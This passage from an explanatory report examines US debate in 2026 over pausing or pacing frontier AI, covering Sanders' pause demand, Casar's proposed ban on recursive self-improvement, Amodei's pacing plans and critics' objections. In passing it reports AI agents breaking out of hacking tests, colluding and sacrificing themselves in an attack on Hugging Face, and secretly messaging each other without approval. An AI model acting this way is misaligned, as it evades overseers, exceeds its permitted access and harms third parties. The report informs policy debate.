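|---|---|
| Mark Kelly, Arizona | Safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies, "now" |
| Brian Schatz, Hawaii | Action before next year |
| Chris Van Hollen, Maryland | Action by Congress |
| Bernie Sanders, Vermont | A pause on advanced AI development "NOW" |

Kelly made the most specific demand apart from Sanders'. In August he had joined Warner in asking how the administration made its decisions, and he now wanted outside examiners to work inside the companies. The examiners could check whether a company was following its own safety policy, which Sanders and Casar had been unable to do from the outside. They might also find problems before a release, but they could not block the release unless Congress gave them that power.

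Schatz said the risks were imminent and called it "absolutely indefensible" to postpone the issue until next year. Van Hollen complained that big technology companies refused to stop, which is close to Sanders' position, but he demanded only that Congress "step up." Mills considered it an open question whether more lawmakers would support restricting the development of AI and not only its release.

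### After the midterm elections

The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections will make it easier for them to question the companies when the new Congress meets in January. The majority party in each chamber chooses the committee chairs, who decide which hearings to hold and can usually issue subpoenas, legal orders to testify or hand over documents. Republicans control both chambers until then, which limited what Schatz and the others could do in November beyond demanding action.

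Democratic committee chairs could call Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to testify under oath, as Casar asked Johnson to arrange in August. They could also demand the logs of the break-ins, which Anthropic withheld from Casar, or ask Meta for a fuller account of its own incident. A company can challenge a subpoena in court but cannot safely ignore it. The committees could receive the logs privately, which would address the main objection to publishing them.

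The power to investigate would not let Democrats impose a pause. A pause would require a bill to pass both chambers, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a vote. Trump could then veto the bill, and Congress could override him only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Sanders would therefore need substantial Republican support even if Democrats held the majority.

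In a podcast interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" dealing only with recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought the bill might attract some Republican votes. He had written "Ban RSI" on X on 6 November, the day after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

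A narrower bill would leave out the new department and the general pause, two of the most ambitious parts of the original. It would focus on the process that worries many critics of an immediate pause, including Patel. It would also address the question about self-improving AI that Casar says OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to answer.

Casar would first have to define what he wants to ban. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill. But Schlangen notes that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it. Its closest provision bans AI that can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Schlangen thinks people could debate whether the doubling that METR found counts as a great acceleration, but "automate" has no qualifier like "greatly". AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments, so Casar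 would have to say how much of that work a model could legally do.

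## The company leaders' alternative: a coordinated slowdown

Like Casar, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic worry about AI that builds better AI. But they want to slow that process rather than ban it, and want their competitors to follow the same rules. Employees of the leading AI companies had set out this position on 28 July, 13 days before Sanders sent his letter.

### What the employees asked for

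*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It said progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, so the world "may need the option to buy time." Its signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not describe the tools, but one would presumably be a way for rival companies and countries to check that the others had slowed down.

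The statement's website counts 1,171 signatories, fewer than in the headline of Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included Amodei and two of his cofounders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines; and some Meta employees.

OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes its statement that AI might someday advance so quickly that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement." OpenAI hoped to help develop the tools for doing so under the US government's leadership.

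Sanders' description of the statement as a call for "a pause button" is partly accurate. The signatories wanted a way to slow down to be ready before it was needed, but they asked the government for help and did not ask their employers to stop. They were concerned with automated AI research in particular, and pacing can mean slowing down without stopping.

### The argument against stopping alone

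According to the statement, every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. If a company slows down while its rival continues, it loses customers, investors and staff. If its rival slows down, the company can pull ahead by continuing. Each company therefore does better by continuing, whatever the other does, and they end up in a race that both consider more dangerous than slowing down together.

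An AI company that stops alone may also let a less careful rival take the lead, leaving the world no safer. Anthropic gave this reason in February when it withdrew its pledge to pause.

How hard a slowdown is to coordinate depends on what the companies want. If each would willingly slow down once the others did, they mainly need a way to check on one another, but if each would rather race ahead while the others slowed down, somebody also has to enforce the agreement. Amodei seems to expect at least one company to race ahead. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes him warning that a single company breaking ranks could endanger the public, even if most of the others operate safely.

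#### Replies to the argument

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work unilaterally over the summer and remained among the leaders. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again in September, for the second time since July. A company can evidently hold back some work for a few weeks and stay among the leaders. These pauses don't show that it could do the same after stopping for a year, which no company has tried.

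The argument also gives every company a reason to wait for the others. *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026), a Times of India article, complained after two weeks of AI executives calling for slower progress that "every one of them is still building what it says it fears." The White House science adviser had told the companies they were free to stop if they thought their products were dangerous.

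Amodei's belief in a "race to the top" weakens the case for waiting for a coordinated slowdown. In his theory, a leading company adopts a responsible practice and its rivals copy it, partly to compete for staff. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. If the theory is right, a company that slowed down alone might lead others to follow. However, rivals are more likely to copy an easy practice than one that sets them back by months.

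Amodei says that the race to the top works better for the leading company, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate."

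#### Competition law

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, which is an obstacle for companies that want to slow down together. According to an article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, the legal risk depends on how much the companies commit to. If each company decides for itself to pause, even under public pressure, they face little risk because they have made no agreement.

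Sanders' approach was therefore legally simpler than the one the company leaders prefer. He publicly asked three competitors to stop at the same time, and each could have agreed without consulting the others. If all three had agreed, none would have lost ground to the other two, although Google and Chinese developers could have continued. But any of the three could have started again whenever it liked.

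Lawfare also describes a more structured proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Testers would examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop working on it and the other companies would pause work on similar models. They would all resume once the danger had been investigated and reduced to meet safety thresholds set in advance. The proposal would provide the trigger and restart rule missing from Sanders' letter, but firmer commitments by the companies could increase the antitrust risk.

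### Amodei's call in September

Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that takes its title from the employees' statement. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents sacrificed themselves for the group. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar goals could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

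He does not cite Sanders among his reasons. Events at his own company that week put more immediate pressure on him. In *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, Nolan (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

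Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of its own employees, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with subjects on which their interests coincide, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

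Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its rivals. The evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. This addresses Casar's complaint ten days earlier that outsiders could not check the company's claims, although the evaluators do not answer to Congress.

Amodei stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and he wanted outside evaluators to confirm that they had.

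Amodei also had an answer to Dwarkesh Patel's question about what a pause would be for. He thought the pause that many scientists and executives proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from their failures. He believed researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them even one or two extra years before AI reached critical capabilities.

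That is a good reason to want more time now, but much of it would also support a pause, because researchers could study existing models whether or not companies were training new ones. Amodei's case for continuing depends instead on his beliefs about the benefits of AI and the danger of losing to authoritarian states.

#### Who supported it

Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably within days. By 22 September, the Times of India listed Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among those who agreed that AI was moving too fast. Zuckerberg, the third recipient of Sanders' letter, had argued the opposite in August. A purely voluntary agreement might therefore fail, because Meta could continue while its competitors slowed down.

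Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but did not want the industry to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement among the leading companies could help them keep their lead even if Amodei's concern was sincere.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers pacing more promising than a pause, because a country that stops and later restarts may end up in a worse position. But he wrote on 18 November that "no one knows what that means" in practice. Executives could therefore support pacing in principle without accepting any particular limit on their own companies.

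### The November plan

Amodei gave more detail on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a law for frontier AI companies. He calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He again does not refer to Sanders.

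Amodei adds in parentheses that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that it could build AI safely, "we would stop." This resembles the pledge Anthropic withdrew in February but is weaker, because the 2023 policy tied a pause to specific safety levels, while Amodei does not say what evidence would lead Anthropic to that conclusion.

#### The five principles

Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents, with sensitive details going only to regulators or independent evaluators.

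**Outside testing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

Every frontier company would have to give evaluators inside the company the access that Anthropic had granted voluntarily. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar steps.

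Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He does not propose banning all use of AI in AI research, since companies already use it to write code and filter training data. Under his proposal, a company that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

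The law would also limit how fast AI capabilities advance across all companies. One way is to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which Lifland favors. According to Lifland, Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is the most concrete of these proposals, and Amodei's answer to where to draw the line in AI research. It is also easier to apply than a ban on "automating" research, because a regulator would not have to decide how much of the work a model is doing. But a company could keep using its older models during the wait. The rule would also need a definition of "significantly greater capabilities," or a company might divide a large advance into small ones that each fell outside it.

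#### What Anthropic adopted alone

Acting alone, Anthropic will wait only 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei admits that this is much shorter than the two or three months he recommends if every company has to wait, but thinks it is enough to prevent a new model from being used immediately to build its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes the gap to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with one another.

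Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and promised a longer delay if its safety work was not ready. It used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Unlike its summer pauses, which allowed the company to repair particular tests and training environments, this one delayed the main training of a new model.

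Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated how much these measures would slow progress. Their figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

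They calculated that the six-week pretraining delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which they considered a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the resulting improvements can go into the delayed model. By these estimates, even the full wait would provide far less than the one or two years that Amodei wanted in September. Most of that time would have to come from his fifth principle, which is the least specific.

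Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was harsher. In September he had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow to 50. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), written after he read the new essay, changes the 50 to 85 and repeats that the driver needs to stop. The comparison assumes that the cliff is close and that slowing down does not help anyone see it. Amodei believes that careful testing does help, so the two disagree about how well researchers can recognize danger in time.

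### How the plan differs from Sanders' pause

Sanders' letter contained few details, so the table also draws on the bill he introduced in September.

| | Sanders | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Training advanced models | Stops until a new department has set rules | Continues unless the government blocks it |
| Using AI to improve AI | Stops along with other advanced development, with a permanent ban on automating research | Allowed after a wait |
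| Superintelligence | Permanently banned | Allowed if companies can build it safely |
| Checks on companies | Government approval before development and release | Risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside the company |
| China | The United States pauses first and seeks an international ban | The United States limits China's access to chips and seeks some cooperation |

The main difference is that Sanders' bill would make a company wait when nobody knows whether its model is safe, while Amodei's plan would let it continue until the government finds an unacceptable risk. The government may often struggle to find one, since Anthropic admitted in August that its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements in its models.

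The two proposals are closer on the government's powers. Amodei would let the government block a model's training and internal use, so a strict regulator could impose something like Sanders' pause one model at a time.

Two parts of Amodei's plan might have helped with the summer's break-ins. Evaluators working inside OpenAI might have noticed the unapproved messages its agents began sending each other in May, and a required check of Anthropic's tests might have revealed the open internet connection. The waiting period would not have helped, because the models were taking hacking tests, not doing AI research.

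Altman and Brockman took a slightly different position in a post published the same day as Amodei's essay. They called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people," arguing that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, writes that Amodei worries more about how fast AI advances, while the OpenAI leaders worry more about how far it gets ahead of people. A limit on intelligence is closer to Sanders' ban, but Altman and Brockman would raise their limit as safety techniques improved, while Sanders wants his ban to be permanent.

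### Sacks' objections

Amodei's plan met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic," according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called it "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Sacks also dismissed the idea as a "DMV for AI," a reference to the state driver's license offices notorious for long waits, and objected that regulation would help China. Amodei's essay at least partly answers each objection.

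#### Regulatory capture

*Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by another critic, makes the argument at more length. It compares Amodei to a drug company that designs the approval process for generic drugs and makes it too expensive for its competitors. It argues that safety concerns would serve the same purpose in AI and that stricter rules would entrench Anthropic.

Some features of the November plan do not fit this theory. A company seeking protection would normally want a single federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and some immunity from lawsuits if it complied. Amodei opposes both. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. The waiting period would also most hurt the company with the best model for AI research.

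The suspicion is still reasonable, because rules that slow every company tend to preserve their current ranking, and Anthropic is near the top. But a rule isn't wrong just because Anthropic would benefit from it. Congress could reduce the danger by taking advice from people who don't work for AI companies, as Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, recommended to Stanton.

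#### Bureaucracy

Amodei shares some of the worry behind the DMV comparison. He wants a clear procedure for deciding whether to block a model, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls," and would let licensed private organizations do some of the testing. Lifland supports the power to block models but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgments while the science of measuring AI risk is so immature.

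In June, a sudden order from the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which contradicts another implication of Sacks' comparison, that the alternative is to leave companies alone. A published procedure might be slower than such an order, but companies would know what they had to do.

#### China

Amodei's first reason for rejecting a pause is that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI before democracies do. Sacks uses much the same argument against Amodei. They disagree about how much of its lead over China the United States can give up for safety.

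Amodei's answer is to slow China down too. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese developers from using foreign data centers remotely, and protect American models and research secrets from theft. He would also crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. If these measures worked, American companies could take more time without losing their lead. But the measures would do little about the knowledge China already has, and they could make Beijing less willing to cooperate on safety, the third step of Amodei's September plan. He did welcome a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

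Lifland thinks that the American lead is too short for the United States to solve the problem alone, and that Amodei relies too heavily on a domestic slowdown. On that view, Amodei's plan has the same weakness as a unilateral American pause, except that it would use up the lead more slowly.

Amodei's plan is more modest than Sanders' bill, but it may not be much easier to pass while Trump is president. Cohen told Stanton that he expected Democrats to try to regulate AI and the administration to "veto anything enacted." But Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thought Republicans had seen the consequences of their inaction and might work with Democrats on AI safety.
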